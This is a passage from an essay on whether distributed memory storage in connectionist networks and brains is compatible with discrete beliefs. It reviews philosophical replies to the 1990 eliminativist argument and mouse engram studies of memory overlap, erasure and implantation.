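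In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues had hoped that the right account lay somewhere in between. Stich now thought that for cases like this there was no right account. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's judgments, such as whether "Jonah" would refer to a man who never met a great fish but whose story was exaggerated with each telling. A theory of reference can only describe these judgments, and Stich thinks people have no clear judgment when a theory turns out to be badly wrong. He suggests taking a theory one accepts, imagining that its claims turn out to be false one by one, and asking each time whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this stop having a clear opinion. In that case, "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false.

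Stich admits that he lacks the data to show this. People also seem quite sure that phlogiston and witches don't exist, so they can sometimes judge whether something exists even after the theory behind it proves wrong. If Stich is right, though, his doubts weaken the parity argument as much as eliminativism. If commonsense psychology turned out to be badly wrong, neither "people have beliefs" nor "people have no beliefs" would have a definite truth value, so nobody could use the first to refute the claim that distributed storage rules out belief. We could still ask whether anything in Clouseau's head can be lost or act on its own, whether or not we call it a belief.

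### Whether a superposed belief can act alone

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, trace the 1990 argument to the assumption that when the nodes and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, it is very simple and stores its representations in distributed form, yet a modeler can add or delete just one of them.

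A memory with only two connections is enough to show how this is possible. Its output is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where the w's are the weights and each input x is +1, 0 or −1. Let the output measure how strongly the memory counts against the butler's story. A question about the hotel sets the inputs to +1 and +1, and a question about the train sets them to +1 and −1. If the weights are 3 and 1, the outputs are

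hotel: 3 + 1 = 4

train: 3 − 1 = 2

Both answers use both connections, so neither connection belongs to the hotel or to the train. But changing the weights to 2 and 2 erases the information about the train without affecting the hotel:

hotel: 2 + 2 = 4

train: 2 − 2 = 0

This memory can also reproduce each way Clouseau might have reached his conclusion. The information about the hotel is the sum of the weights, and the information about the train is the difference between them. When the inputs are +1 and +1, only the sum affects the output, so the information about the train plays no part, even though every connection that stores it is in use. When the inputs are +1 and −1, only the difference affects the output, so the information about the hotel plays no part. When they are +1 and 0, the output is w₁, which is half the sum plus half the difference, so both contribute.

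Smolensky (1995) defended belief similarly. He held that a network's beliefs are patterns that someone can find by analyzing its weights mathematically. The sum and the difference are very simple examples of such patterns.

Ramsey rejected the counterexample, replying that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both discrete and truly distributed. One could object to the two-connection memory in a similar way. Its weights are real parts but hold both items, whereas the sum and the difference are separate but may seem to be just numbers that an observer calculates. This objection, however, applies a stricter standard than the 1990 paper's. The two-connection memory meets the paper's standard because someone who knew the system could erase one item alone.

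It may not be possible to change one item in Network A without changing others. In the two-connection memory, the inputs for the hotel and the train are different enough that a change in the weights can affect either answer alone. Network A's inputs combine a code for an animal with a code for a feature. If it had only one layer of weights, its totals for "dogs have fur" and "cats have gills" would always add up to the same number as its totals for "dogs have gills" and "cats have fur", so changing one of the four totals would change at least one of the others. A hidden layer removes this constraint, but it doesn't guarantee that any item can change alone.

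So the problem, if there is one, comes from how items share connections. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, also attributes it to this sharing rather than to each item being spread out. Haybron argues that even when storage is shared, it can still be possible to explain what a network does by picking out some of the information in it.

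Haybron builds on a proposal by Clark. Clark agrees that there must be a fact about which belief caused an action, but thinks we can find it by asking what the person would have done without a given belief. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and calls for help. If she hadn't believed there had been a crash, she wouldn't have called. If she hadn't believed that cats have fur, she would have called anyway. So her belief about the crash was a cause of the call and her belief about cats was not, even if her memory is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy".

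Stich replies with the Clouseau case. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train. Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train was then not a cause, even though it was the only one of the two that led him to the conclusion.

This defeats the simple test, but the same difficulty arises outside networks. If two people throw stones at a window and one stone gets there first, the window would have broken without that stone too. A common solution is to ask what would have happened if the first stone had been missing and the second had still not hit the window. We can likewise ask whether Clouseau would have accused the butler if he had lacked the belief about the train and the belief about the hotel had still played no part. This repairs Clark's proposal only for a memory in which one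 belief can change while the other stays as it is, so it cannot show that a memory works that way.

In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark also answers the 1990 paper's point that networks storing the same fact may have nothing in common that a psychologist could generalize about. He argues that a good high-level description may group together physically very different mechanisms. The word "belief" could do this even if it doesn't pick out any discrete state of processing. Forster and Saidel had also challenged the 1990 paper on this point, and Ramsey was more inclined to agree with them here.

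### What everyday talk about belief leaves open

Dennett counts something as a believer if we can reliably predict much of what it does by assuming that it mostly believes what is true and wants what is good for it. He thinks the search for separate states inside a believer is misguided. Schwitzgebel describes belief in terms of dispositions, also without mentioning storage. Someone who believes that the morning train is out of service will tend to say so, plan another way to travel and feel surprised if the train arrives. A person may have only some of these dispositions, and then there may be no simple answer to whether they have the belief. On either account, shared connections are compatible with belief, provided that the person still acts, thinks and feels in the right ways.

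The main objection is that Clouseau's dispositions don't determine which belief led him to accuse the butler. He had all the usual dispositions that go with believing that the hotel was closed and with believing that the train wasn't running, whichever belief he used. If he accused the butler because of his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, something else must have made that true, and the obvious candidate is a separate cause inside him.

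Dennett and Schwitzgebel could say that there would be other differences in what Clouseau was ready to do. If he used the belief about the train, he would probably mention the train first when challenged, and he might check the timetable before telephoning the hotel. If there were no such differences, it is hard to see why anyone would insist that he had used one belief and not the other. But people sometimes misreport their own reasons, and then these signs would point to the wrong belief.

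According to Stich, Clark later accepted a more radical answer and denied that commonsense psychology must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". This makes it hard to exclude things that only behave like believers, such as a robot that looks up its response to each of hundreds of millions of situations in a table, or a human-looking body that Martians operate from far away. Clark tried to exclude them by requiring believers to be able to judge that they have misapplied a concept and to have conscious experiences that involve their concepts. Stich objects that his cat probably can't make such judgments, and that his family would strongly disagree that it has no beliefs.

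Egan has a better answer, because she still treats beliefs as inner causes. When people say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was harming her health, they seem to use "because" in the same sense as when they say a fire started because of an electrical fault. Egan's view resembles functionalism, which identifies a belief by its causal role, such as forming in response to evidence. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept some form of functionalism, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

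According to Egan, people have no shared view about how these inner causes work. By the age of six or seven, children can explain what others do by what they believe and want, but they show no sign of thinking that a belief must have its own part of the brain. She concludes that only a fantastic discovery, such as that most human bodies are under remote control, would show that commonsense psychology is false.

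She also finds a missing step in the 1990 argument. Even if no separate part of a network stands for the closed hotel, the information about the hotel may still have affected what the network did. To rule that out, Ramsey and colleagues would need to show that only a separate part can be a cause, and they don't argue for that.

This is a good reply to the demand for separate parts, but the Clouseau case requires more than Egan allows. If he used one belief and not the other, something about him has to make that true. The two-connection memory shows that shared connections can make it true. But if any change to one item in a memory changed all the others, there might be no fact about which belief he had used. Commonsense psychology would then be wrong about him even if he were not controlled remotely.

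Martin Davies thinks commonsense psychology requires still more. When someone infers that Oscar is unmarried because Oscar is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, Davies holds that a single inner mechanism must be responsible both times. Distributed networks often have no such mechanism. In one that Smolensky discusses, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but share no identical part that stands for coffee. Egan replies that commonsense psychology may require people to have one ability to think about bachelors, but does not specify how that ability works.

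In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents defenders of the 1990 argument with a dilemma. If commonsense psychology requires only that some machinery produce separate beliefs, the claim is too weak for any network to refute. If it requires the machinery itself to be divided in the same way as the beliefs, a network could refute it, but Bogdan thinks nobody has shown that commonsense psychology makes this claim. Introspection doesn't show it. When he observes his own undirected thinking, he finds mostly loose associations of half-formed ideas, and he remarks that if this were evidence about the mind's architecture, connectionism "would win hands down".

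The dilemma leaves out machinery that keeps beliefs functionally separate without having one part per belief, as the two-connection memory does. Some networks would not keep beliefs separate even in this sense. Bogdan is more convincing when he distinguishes people's skill at explaining one another from their opinions about the mind, which he says are often silly. Stich wanted researchers to find out what ordinary people think a belief is, but it would be more useful to know what has to be true for people's explanations to be correct, and a survey of opinions might not reveal that. Cases like Clouseau's suggest that at least some of these explanations require one belief to have an effect while another does not.

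### Which party does she remember?

Philosophers of memory have a similar dispute about events. According to the causal theory of memory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966, a person remembers a party only if the experience of it left something in her, a *memory trace*, that now helps her think about it. *Representing the past* (Robins, 2016) illustrates the need for a trace with a woman who finds her old journals and reads about events she hasn't thought about for decades. The journals may have prompted her to remember the events, or she may have completely forgotten them and be learning about them again. Her thoughts could be equally accurate either way, and the feeling of remembering is not a reliable guide. The difference is whether her thoughts come from a trace the events left at the time or from one she has just acquired by reading.

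John Sutton (1998) holds that memory traces are superposed. He writes that "memories are blended, not laid down independently once and for all" (quoted in Robins). On his view, a person who recalls a party rebuilds the memory from whatever the network contains at the time of recall. Sven Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian have both adopted superposed traces while defending versions of the causal theory, but Robins argues that such traces are incompatible with that theory.

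She asks us to imagine a network with nodes such as *party*, *birthday*, *wine*, *restaurant* and *cake*. The link between two nodes becomes stronger when they occur together. A woman goes to a birthday party at a restaurant where there is wine, which strengthens the links among those four nodes. If she soon tries to recall the last party she attended, activity starts at *party* and spreads along the strongest and most recent links, so she recalls the right things. But then she drinks wine at a gallery opening and goes to a restaurant for a work dinner, and each occasion changes some of the same links. When she tries again to recall the party, she may put together something different.

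Even when she correctly recalls drinking wine at this party, it is hard to say which experience led to the memory. Suppose, to simplify, that the link between *party* and *wine* just counts the parties at which she has drunk wine, and that this one raised the count from 11 to 12. The number 12 doesn't record which parties it includes, so nothing in the network shows that the wine she recalls comes from this party and not from one of the other eleven. Clouseau's case raised a similar difficulty, because it was hard to say which belief led to a conclusion.

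Bernecker or Michaelian could reply that a cause need not leave an identifiable mark. Without this party the count would be 11, so the party made a difference. Robins accepts that a past event keeps contributing to the strength of the links. But relearning contributes too. If the woman forgot the party and then read about it in her journal, the party and the journal would both have strengthened the same links. The causal theory depends on distinguishing the party's effect from the reading's, and a running total doesn't preserve that distinction.

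A defender might say that the trace is a disposition to form the memory. Robins asks what this disposition consists in. If it is only an ability to represent the party, the theory is much like the 1966 one and doesn't need distributed traces. If it is a set of instructions for rebuilding the memory, those instructions seem to be a representation of the party themselves. And if it is a set of connection strengths, later events will gradually change it.

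De Brigard avoids the conflict by accepting distributed traces and giving up the causal theory. In a 2014 paper, he treats recollection as a form of hypothetical thinking about events, so rebuilding a memory out of typical pieces doesn't have to be a malfunction. Andonovski avoids the conflict in the opposite way, by proposing mental files with a separate index entry for each event.

Many memory scientists favor blended traces because they explain why people so often confuse the details of similar events. Robins doesn't reject blended traces, but she asks whether they explain accurate memories equally well. People can remember a strange event that happened once, long ago, and a network biased toward recent and frequent combinations should have trouble producing that memory.

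### Nodes that stand for things

Another of Robins's points matters more for the parity argument. The party network spreads a memory over several nodes, but each node stands for something, and the node for *party* means the same thing in every memory that includes it. She contrasts this with a network whose units have no meanings of their own. There, *party* might be a pattern over units 2, 4 and 6, and *bicycle* a pattern over units 2, 5 and 7. The two patterns share unit 2, but that unit doesn't add the same bit of meaning to both. Network A also spreads its information over hidden units that mean nothing individually.

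The 1990 argument applies only to networks whose hidden units don't stand for anything one could name. Evidence that people store events as overlapping sets of meaningful features therefore doesn't show that human memory is of this kind. For beliefs about general facts, it may even suggest that memory is not. In the party network, no part belongs only to the memory of one party, but the general association between parties and cake has its own link. A modeler could cut that link without affecting the one between *dog* and *leash*. If people's knowledge of animals were stored this way, the link between *kangaroo* and *marsupial* would be a good candidate for a discrete belief. Gallistel would object that a bare link doesn't specify how the two are related, but the labelled links in Collins and Quillian's semantic networks do specify this.

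Defenders of parity can question how literally to take the party network, which Robins herself calls oversimplified. Bernecker writes that traces store information in the strengths of connections between neurons, and a single neuron need not stand for wine or for restaurants. Robins also leaves open how the nodes get their meanings, so each node might be a pattern over many units that have no meaning individually. Memories of parties would then share features, and the features would share neurons. The shared neurons would make the brain like Network A, but people's tendency to mix up similar parties is evidence only that their memories share features.

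## Where a single memory lies in the brain

To find out whether memories share neurons, researchers have studied brains, mostly those of rats and mice. At first they removed pieces of the brain and tested what the animal could still do. More recently, they have marked the cells that are active while an animal learns and checked whether the same cells become active when it remembers.

### What Lashley's rats could still do

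Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, studied memory and the brain for 33 years and summarized the results in *In Search of the Engram* (1950). He taught animals a habit, cut or removed part of their cortex, and tested them again. Mosby describes what the animals could still do in *Notes on Lashley's search for the engram*. Rats had learned to jump toward a white triangle and away from a white X, and to do the opposite when the background was striped. They could still do this after Lashley removed their motor cortex. Monkeys that lost their motor areas needed time to recover, but twelve weeks later they could open familiar latch boxes as well as before. Cuts through a rat's cortex left a maze habit intact unless the cuts separated a sensory area from the rest of the cortex.

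How well a rat remembered a maze after a brain injury seemed to depend more on how much cortex it had lost than on which part. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes an experiment in which 19 healthy rats learned a maze before Lashley injured between 14 and 50 per cent of each rat's cortex. In general, rats with small injuries still knew the way, but rats that lost half the cortex or more might have to learn it again. Lashley called the effect of injury size "mass action" and the apparent interchangeability of areas "equipotentiality". *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) reports that he concluded that memories are spread across functional areas of the cortex and are not isolated connections between inputs and outputs.

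The pattern did not hold in every case. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley collected 22 correlations between the size of an injury and an animal's performance. A correlation of 0 means size made no difference, and 1 means performance got steadily worse as injuries got larger. Thirteen were above 0.5, but six were below 0.1. For some tasks, an animal's ability depended on whether one particular area was intact.

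The highest correlation, 0.86, was for a maze with eight blind alleys. But those rats learned the maze after the operation, so the figure measures how well a damaged brain learns rather than where a brain stores what it has already learned. When rats learned such a maze before the operation, the correlation was only 0.51. For a maze with one blind alley, it was 0.

Mazes may also make a memory look more evenly spread than it is. A rat can find its way by the smell of the wood, the light in the room and the feel of the floor. If different areas store different cues, any injury will remove some of them, and a larger injury will remove more. This can't be the whole explanation, because rats that were already blind could no longer master a maze after Lashley removed their visual cortex. That area must do something besides process sight. Large injuries are also hard to interpret because they inevitably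 damage structures beneath the cortex, as Lashley and Wiley acknowledged.

### Spread out or shared

Even if all of Lashley's results were secure, they wouldn't show that memories share cells. Suppose a rat's memory of a maze uses 5 per cent of the cells in its cortex, scattered at random, and no other memory uses those cells. An injury that destroys a fifth of the cortex would destroy about a fifth of the memory's cells, wherever the injury is. A larger injury would destroy more. Lashley would therefore have found both mass action and equipotentiality in a brain whose memories were entirely separate.

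Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping memory at scale*, point out that removing large areas of cortex never erased one specific memory. But a surgeon could hardly remove one memory alone if the cells of different memories lay side by side. Similarly, drilling into a computer's memory chip could hardly remove a single sentence if the word processor had stored it across distant addresses.

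Lashley's experiments are therefore mainly evidence about whether a memory has its own place in the brain. The 1990 argument against belief depends instead on memories sharing parts. If two memories use the same parts, it may be impossible to lose one without damaging the other, whether they occupy a small area or are spread widely across the brain.

### How researchers mark the cells

To look for shared cells, researchers must first identify the cells that belong to a memory. West (2025), in *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity*, explains the biology behind the usual method. When a neuron is strongly active, chemical signals travel to its nucleus and switch on certain genes within minutes. Biologists call these *immediate early genes*, and the best known is Fos.

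Researchers can attach another gene to the switch that controls Fos. In one common version, a cell that switches on Fos also makes channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets light make the cell fire. An antibiotic in the mouse's food blocks this process, so researchers stop giving the drug about a day before training and start again afterwards. During training, the mouse receives electric shocks in a particular box. Later, researchers put the mouse in a harmless box and shine light through a thin fiber onto the cells that made channelrhodopsin. If the mouse freezes, as frightened mice do, they take this as a sign that the light made it remember the shocks.

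By a common definition, an engram cell is a neuron that is active during learning, changes as a result, and is active again at recall. A Fos tag shows only that the cell was active enough to switch on the Fos gene. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no universally accepted definition of an engram cell and that most studies rely on such tags.

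Tagging usually takes place over hours, so it also picks up cells that were active before or after the shocks and may not belong to the memory. Switching on an immediate early gene also doesn't always matter for lasting change. West gives the example of Egr1, which is switched on by light in the developing visual cortex. When an experimenter closes one eye of a young mouse, the visual cortex shifts its responses toward the open eye, and this shift is normal even in mice without Egr1.

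Tagging can also miss cells that belong to the engram. Which immediate early genes switch on together depends on the brain region and on whether the experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Bai and colleagues say it is unresolved whether researchers using different genes identify the same engram cells.

Part of the memory trace may lie outside neurons, in *astrocytes*, star-shaped cells that surround synapses and exchange chemical signals with neurons. Bai and colleagues describe preliminary evidence that small groups of astrocytes become active during learning, and that disrupting their communication with neurons impairs recall. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (2026) reports that a lack of tools has held back attempts to prove that astrocytes play a role in recall.

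Even if astrocytes play a role in memory, they may help neurons retrieve memories without storing anything themselves. But if astrocytes do store part of a memory, different memories may share more of the brain than neuron counts suggest. One astrocyte touches a great many synapses, so a change in it could affect several memories.

### A map of one fear memory

Most engram studies have examined one brain region at a time, according to *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research*. Roy, Park and colleagues examined 247 regions in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022). They tagged active cells in ten mice while the mice learned to fear a box, in nine others while they remembered it a day later, and in seven that stayed in their home cages. The researchers then made the brains transparent and used software to count the tagged cells.

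In 117 regions, both learning and recall activated significantly more cells than staying at home did. Roy and colleagues treated these as the regions most likely to contain engram cells. But they had compared different mice, so the counts couldn't show that the same cells were active both times. In another nine mice, they tagged the cells active during learning and stained those active during recall three days later. In 88 regions, more cells were active both times than chance would predict. The two analyses agreed on about 60 per cent of the regions.

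They then used light to activate tagged cells in twelve regions. In nine regions, this made the mice freeze in a harmless box. The nine included parts of the hippocampus and amygdala, where other researchers had already found engram cells, and seven regions where nobody had shown them for this kind of memory. Activating randomly chosen cells in these regions didn't make mice freeze. Two of the three regions that didn't produce freezing were sensory areas that hadn't passed either of the earlier analyses. The third, a part of the thalamus, had passed the first analysis but showed no significant reactivation at recall.

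Finally, Roy and colleagues used a drug to activate the tagged cells in several regions at once. The mice showed more fear than when the researchers activated a single group of cells. One would expect this if each region held part of the memory and natural recall used many regions together.

The evidence that this memory spreads over many regions is strong, although 117 is a count of likely sites and Roy and colleagues tested only a dozen regions directly. It is less clear that each site stores part of the memory. One of the nine is the periaqueductal gray, which helps produce freezing. Its tagged cells may have been active because the mouse froze during training, and reactivating them could make it freeze without remembering anything. Activating several regions at once might also just stimulate the fear system more strongly.

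The map can't show whether memories share cells, because the mice learned to fear only one box. A cell that was part of this memory might also have been part of hundreds of others, or of none.

### Dividing one engram

In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) used a much faster tag to study one region of the hippocampus. The tag marks a cell only if blue light reaches it while its calcium level is high, which happens when a neuron fires. By switching the light on and off, the researchers could tag the cells that were active during a period of just a few seconds.

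The researchers divided the lesson into four parts: before the shocks, during them, while the mouse was freezing afterwards, and while it was not freezing. For each mouse, they chose one part and tagged cells active during it. The next day, activating the shock cells or the freezing cells made mice freeze in a harmless box, but activating the other groups did not. When mice were in the original box, blocking the shock or freezing cells made them freeze less, while blocking the other groups made no difference.

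One experiment tested whether the light triggered freezing directly. Mice also freeze when something moves overhead, but this didn't make them afraid of the place where it happened. When Pouget and colleagues tagged hippocampal cells during that kind of freezing and reactivated them later, the mice didn't freeze. So, at least in the hippocampus, the effect seems to depend on a memory.

They also recorded individual cells in nine other mice. To measure the overlap between two groups, they divided the number of cells in both groups by the number in at least one. During learning, the four groups overlapped by about 1 per cent on average. Most pairs overlapped less than expected by chance, but the shock cells overlapped with the two later groups about as much as expected. At recall, the cells active during freezing and those active at other times overlapped by about 15 per cent, and activating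 either group could make mice freeze.

These percentages describe overlap between parts of one memory, not between two memories. An ordinary Fos tag lasting hours could mark all four groups, including cells that can be blocked without reducing fear. So when a study finds that two memories share tagged cells, some of those cells may be ones that neither memory needs.

However, the test measures only fear. The cells active before the shocks could help the mouse remember what the box looks like. Blocking them didn't make the mouse less afraid of the box, so it could apparently still recognize it, but it might have lost some detail that doesn't affect freezing.

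### Why two memories use the same cells

A brain region usually has many more neurons than one memory uses. Which neurons take part depends partly on excitability, or how easily a neuron fires in response to a given input. Bai and colleagues report that neurons that are more excitable during learning are more likely to join an engram. Learning also makes the neurons that join more excitable for a while, so many of them are likely to take part again if another event happens within a few hours. By the next day or two, other neurons may be more excitable.

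Cai and colleagues (2016) found that when mice explored two places within hours of each other, the memories shared more cells in the hippocampus than when the visits were a week apart. Rashid and colleagues (2016) found similar sharing in the amygdala between fear memories that mice formed within hours of each other.

*Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories formed close in time* (Sehgal, Almeida Filho et al., 2025) extended this work to a region of cortex important for remembering places. Twelve mice explored one box and, about a week later, two more boxes five hours apart. The groups of cells for the two boxes explored five hours apart overlapped more than those for boxes explored a week apart.

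This sharing affects behavior. If mice explore two boxes within hours of each other and then receive shocks in one, they later freeze in both. When the visits are two days apart, the fear normally doesn't spread. But when Sehgal and colleagues reactivated the first box's cells on the day between the visits, fear of the second box spread to the first. Reactivating a small random group of cells did not have this effect.

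A mouse's memories could be discrete even if it comes to fear one box because of shocks in another. In Collins and Quillian's semantic network, activation could spread from one box's node to the other's, so that one memory calls up the other, even though a modeler could delete either node alone.

Sehgal and colleagues also found signs of how linked memories might stay distinct. Mice explored two different boxes five hours apart, and the most active cells contributed most to the similarity between the activity patterns for the two boxes. When the researchers left the most active tenth of the cells out of the analysis, the patterns became more distinct. The researchers suggest that the most active cells link the memories, while less active cells preserve differences between the places.

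### Shared cells and shared synapses

In Network A, the same weights store many propositions. The closest equivalent in a brain would be several memories using the same synapses, not just the same neurons. A neuron can have thousands of synapses, so two memories could use the same neuron through different synapses.

Sehgal and colleagues looked for sharing at this smaller scale by recording from dendrites, the branches of neurons. The same stretches of dendrite were more likely to be active in two boxes when the visits were five hours apart than when they were a week apart. They also counted new spines on the dendrites. When the visits were five hours apart, dendrites that gained more spines after one visit tended to gain more after the other (a correlation of 0.37). There was no significant correlation when the visits were a week apart.

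The new spines also grew near each other. When two visits were five hours apart, 43 per cent of the spines that grew after the second visit were within five thousandths of a millimeter of spines that had grown after the first. When the visits were a week apart, the figure was 20 per cent. In mice that stayed in their home cages, it was about 32 per cent over either interval, so the visits had a smaller effect than the difference between 43 and 20 per cent suggests.

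Reactivating the branches was enough to link two memories. Sehgal and colleagues had mice visit two boxes two days apart. They made recently active branches sensitive to light and activated them on the day between the visits. In recordings from brain tissue, this light caused only small voltage changes and did not make the neurons fire. Even so, mice that were shocked in the second box also became afraid of the first.

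These results suggest that linked memories can occupy neighboring synapses on the same branch. If each memory had its own synapses, an intervention that targeted only one memory's synapses might weaken that memory and spare the other, even though the two shared cells. But forming the two memories might also have strengthened some of the same older synapses, which counting new spines wouldn't reveal.

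A neuron shared by two memories creates another problem, because it sends the same impulses to its targets whichever inputs made it fire. As with the weights in Network A, changing one of the neuron's outgoing synapses could affect both memories, even if their inputs to it were completely separate.

### How much overlap there is

After mice explored a box, Sehgal and colleagues found their tag in about 4.7 per cent of neurons in the region, while 8.5 per cent were positive for Fos. For a memory of shocks in a box, about 6 per cent were tagged. If two memories this sparse each used a random 5 per cent of cells, they would share only 0.25 per cent of all cells, and 95 per cent of the cells in either memory would not belong to the other.

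But a mouse has more than two memories. If every memory used its own random 5 per cent of cells, the chance that a given cell in one memory belonged to none of *n* others would be

0.95ⁿ

With 14 other memories, about 49% of a memory's cells would belong to it alone. With 100 others, only about 0.6% would. The brain doesn't assign cells to memories at random, and memories that form close together in time share more of them. Still, the calculation shows how any two memories can share few cells even though almost every cell serves more than one memory.

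In Network A, by contrast, "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" share most of their active input units, and every proposition goes through the same hidden units. In the random example, disabling every cell in one memory would disable only about 5 per cent of the cells in each of the others. The other memories could survive if brains tolerate small losses, as Lashley's rats with small injuries seemed to do.

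So the premise that human memory is like Network A combines two claims. The first, that a single memory spreads over many cells and regions, is well supported, at least in mice. The second, that memories overlap too much to be lost separately, is much less certain. Memories do share cells, but memories of separate events may share few enough that an animal could lose one and keep the other. The main uncertainty is about very similar memories. Memories of two facts about kangaroos might share far more cells than a mouse's memories of two boxes it explored a week apart. Even then, counting shared cells wouldn't show whether a person could lose one fact alone. To find out, researchers would have to try to remove one memory and then test the memories most similar to it.

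## Whether one memory can be added or erased alone

Henry forgot only where his keys were. Researchers learned to erase a memory in a mouse several years before they tested whether doing so left a closely related memory intact.

### Killing the cells that took up a fear

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Han and colleagues taught mice to fear a tone by following it with a shock to the feet. This kind of learning depends on the lateral amygdala. To influence which neurons there took part, they used a virus to give a small share of them extra CREB, a protein that makes neurons more excitable. The same laboratory had earlier found that such neurons were about three times as likely as their neighbors to be active after training or testing.

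In specially bred mice, the virus also gave these neurons a receptor for diphtheria toxin that mouse cells normally lack. Injecting the toxin after training killed the neurons with extra CREB and spared the rest. The mice then froze very little when they heard the tone, and the fear had not come back 12 days later. When the toxin killed a similar number of randomly chosen neurons, the mice still remembered. They also remembered when it killed neurons that had received extra CREB only after training, too late to affect which neurons took part in the memory.

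The mice that lost their fear could learn it again, so the amygdala still worked. But all these controls compare different mice, so none shows a single mouse losing one fear and keeping another. If the same neurons had taken part in a second fear, the toxin would probably have damaged that too.

### Turning a memory on

Liu and colleagues (2012) tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while mice received shocks. When they later shone light on those cells in a different box, the mice froze. Mice that had never been shocked did not freeze, and neither did mice that had been shocked in one place but had their cells tagged in another, harmless place. The second control is more informative because it shows that the light did not just release whatever fear the mouse had.

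The cells also matter when a mouse remembers without light activating them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, lists an experiment in which silencing such cells during recall made mice less afraid.

So one memory can apparently be active while a second one that would also cause freezing stays inactive. As with the piano chords, this doesn't show that either can disappear alone. The light may also have brought back harmless memories, which would have gone unnoticed because a mouse has no reason to freeze at them.

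### Adding a memory

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes an early attempt to add a memory, in which researchers artificially reactivated the cells for one place while mice received shocks in another. The resulting memory mixed the two places. The mice were later afraid only when they were in the second place and the researchers reactivated the cells for the first.

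Ramirez and colleagues (2013) had more success with the dentate gyrus, in an experiment annotated for students in Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories*. They tagged the cells that were active while mice explored one box, then reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks in a second box. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze more than control mice, although they had never been shocked there. The fear was specific to that box, and recalling it activated brain regions similar to those that natural fear activates.

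The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the tag marked 40 to 70 per cent of the cells. If the memories of two boxes each used a random 55 per cent of cells, more than half the cells for one would also belong to the other, and reactivating the first box's cells would hardly distinguish it from the second. The light could also explain the failure. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* mentions an earlier finding that the standard 20 flashes per second didn't reliably bring back memories from CA1.

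In these experiments, the mice had at least visited the box they came to fear. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, used light to stimulate the brain in place of both a real odor and a real reward or punishment. They stimulated one glomerulus, a small cluster in the brain's smell system that receives signals from a single type of odor receptor. At the same time, they stimulated one of two pathways into a region of the midbrain, either one that produces aversion or one that produces reward.

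The researchers then put the mice in a box with the orange-like odor of acetophenone at one end and the spicy odor of carvone at the other. In *How manipulating rodent memories can elucidate neurological function*, Dance describes a mouse heading toward the acetophenone, which it had never smelled. Mice trained with the aversive pathway avoided acetophenone. The training worked only if the two kinds of stimulation came together, and the mice's response was specific to the odor. As with a natural memory, the response required an active basolateral amygdala.

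This method adds a memory very cleanly, but adding one alone also means leaving earlier memories unchanged. To test that, researchers could teach the mice about several other odors, implant the new memory, and then check whether the mice still respond correctly to the earlier odors.

### Cells that two memories share

Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues (2017), in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, tested two memories in the same mouse. The mice first learned to avoid a saccharin solution because they became ill after drinking it. A few days later, they learned that a tone came before a shock. Over three sessions, the researchers then linked the two memories by playing the tone whenever the mice licked the saccharin. After that, the taste of saccharin alone could make the mice freeze.

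The linked memories also shared more cells in the basolateral amygdala. Of the cells active during recall of either memory, 15.2 per cent were active for both, compared with 9.1 per cent in mice that tasted the saccharin without hearing the tone in those sessions and 8.2 per cent in mice that stayed in their home cages.

To test what the shared cells did, Yokose and colleagues tagged cells that were active when a mouse recalled the tone and again when it recalled the taste. Only these cells made a protein that let light silence them. When the researchers silenced them in 13 mice, saccharin caused much less freezing than in 12 mice whose cells they left alone. The freezing came back in a later test without the light. Even with the light on, the mice avoided saccharin as strongly as before. In a separate comparison of eight mice with seven, silencing the shared cells didn't reduce freezing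 at the tone either.

The method could weaken a memory. When Yokose and colleagues silenced all the cells tagged during the tone training, not only the shared ones, mice froze less at the tone.

The paper reports that the shared cells made up about 20 per cent of the cells active for one memory and 37 per cent of those active for the other. Mice could apparently recall both memories without the shared cells, so a mouse can lose the link between two memories and keep both. But the shared cells may still have stored part of the original memories. The remaining cells may have made up for the loss, and a comparison of eight mice with seven could easily miss a modest weakening.

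Another result from the same experiment is probably compatible with separate storage, although it looks less favorable. Yokose and colleagues used a drug to block protein synthesis in the amygdala just after the mice had recalled the taste memory, a treatment that can weaken a recalled memory. In mice with linked memories, this also weakened the fear of the tone, although the researchers had not played the tone that day. In mice without the link, the fear of the tone survived. Saccharin probably now reminded the mice with linked memories of the tone, which exposed both memories to the drug. If so, the two memories weakened together because the mice recalled them together, not because they were inseparable in storage.

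### Synapses that belong to one memory

The same laboratory next tried to remove one of two memories that shared neurons. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, trained mice to fear a 7 kHz tone and, five hours later, a 2 kHz tone. In each session, the mice heard one 30-second tone that ended with a two-second shock. In a separate test, two groups of 11 mice could tell the tones apart, so fear of one wouldn't be mistaken for fear of the other.

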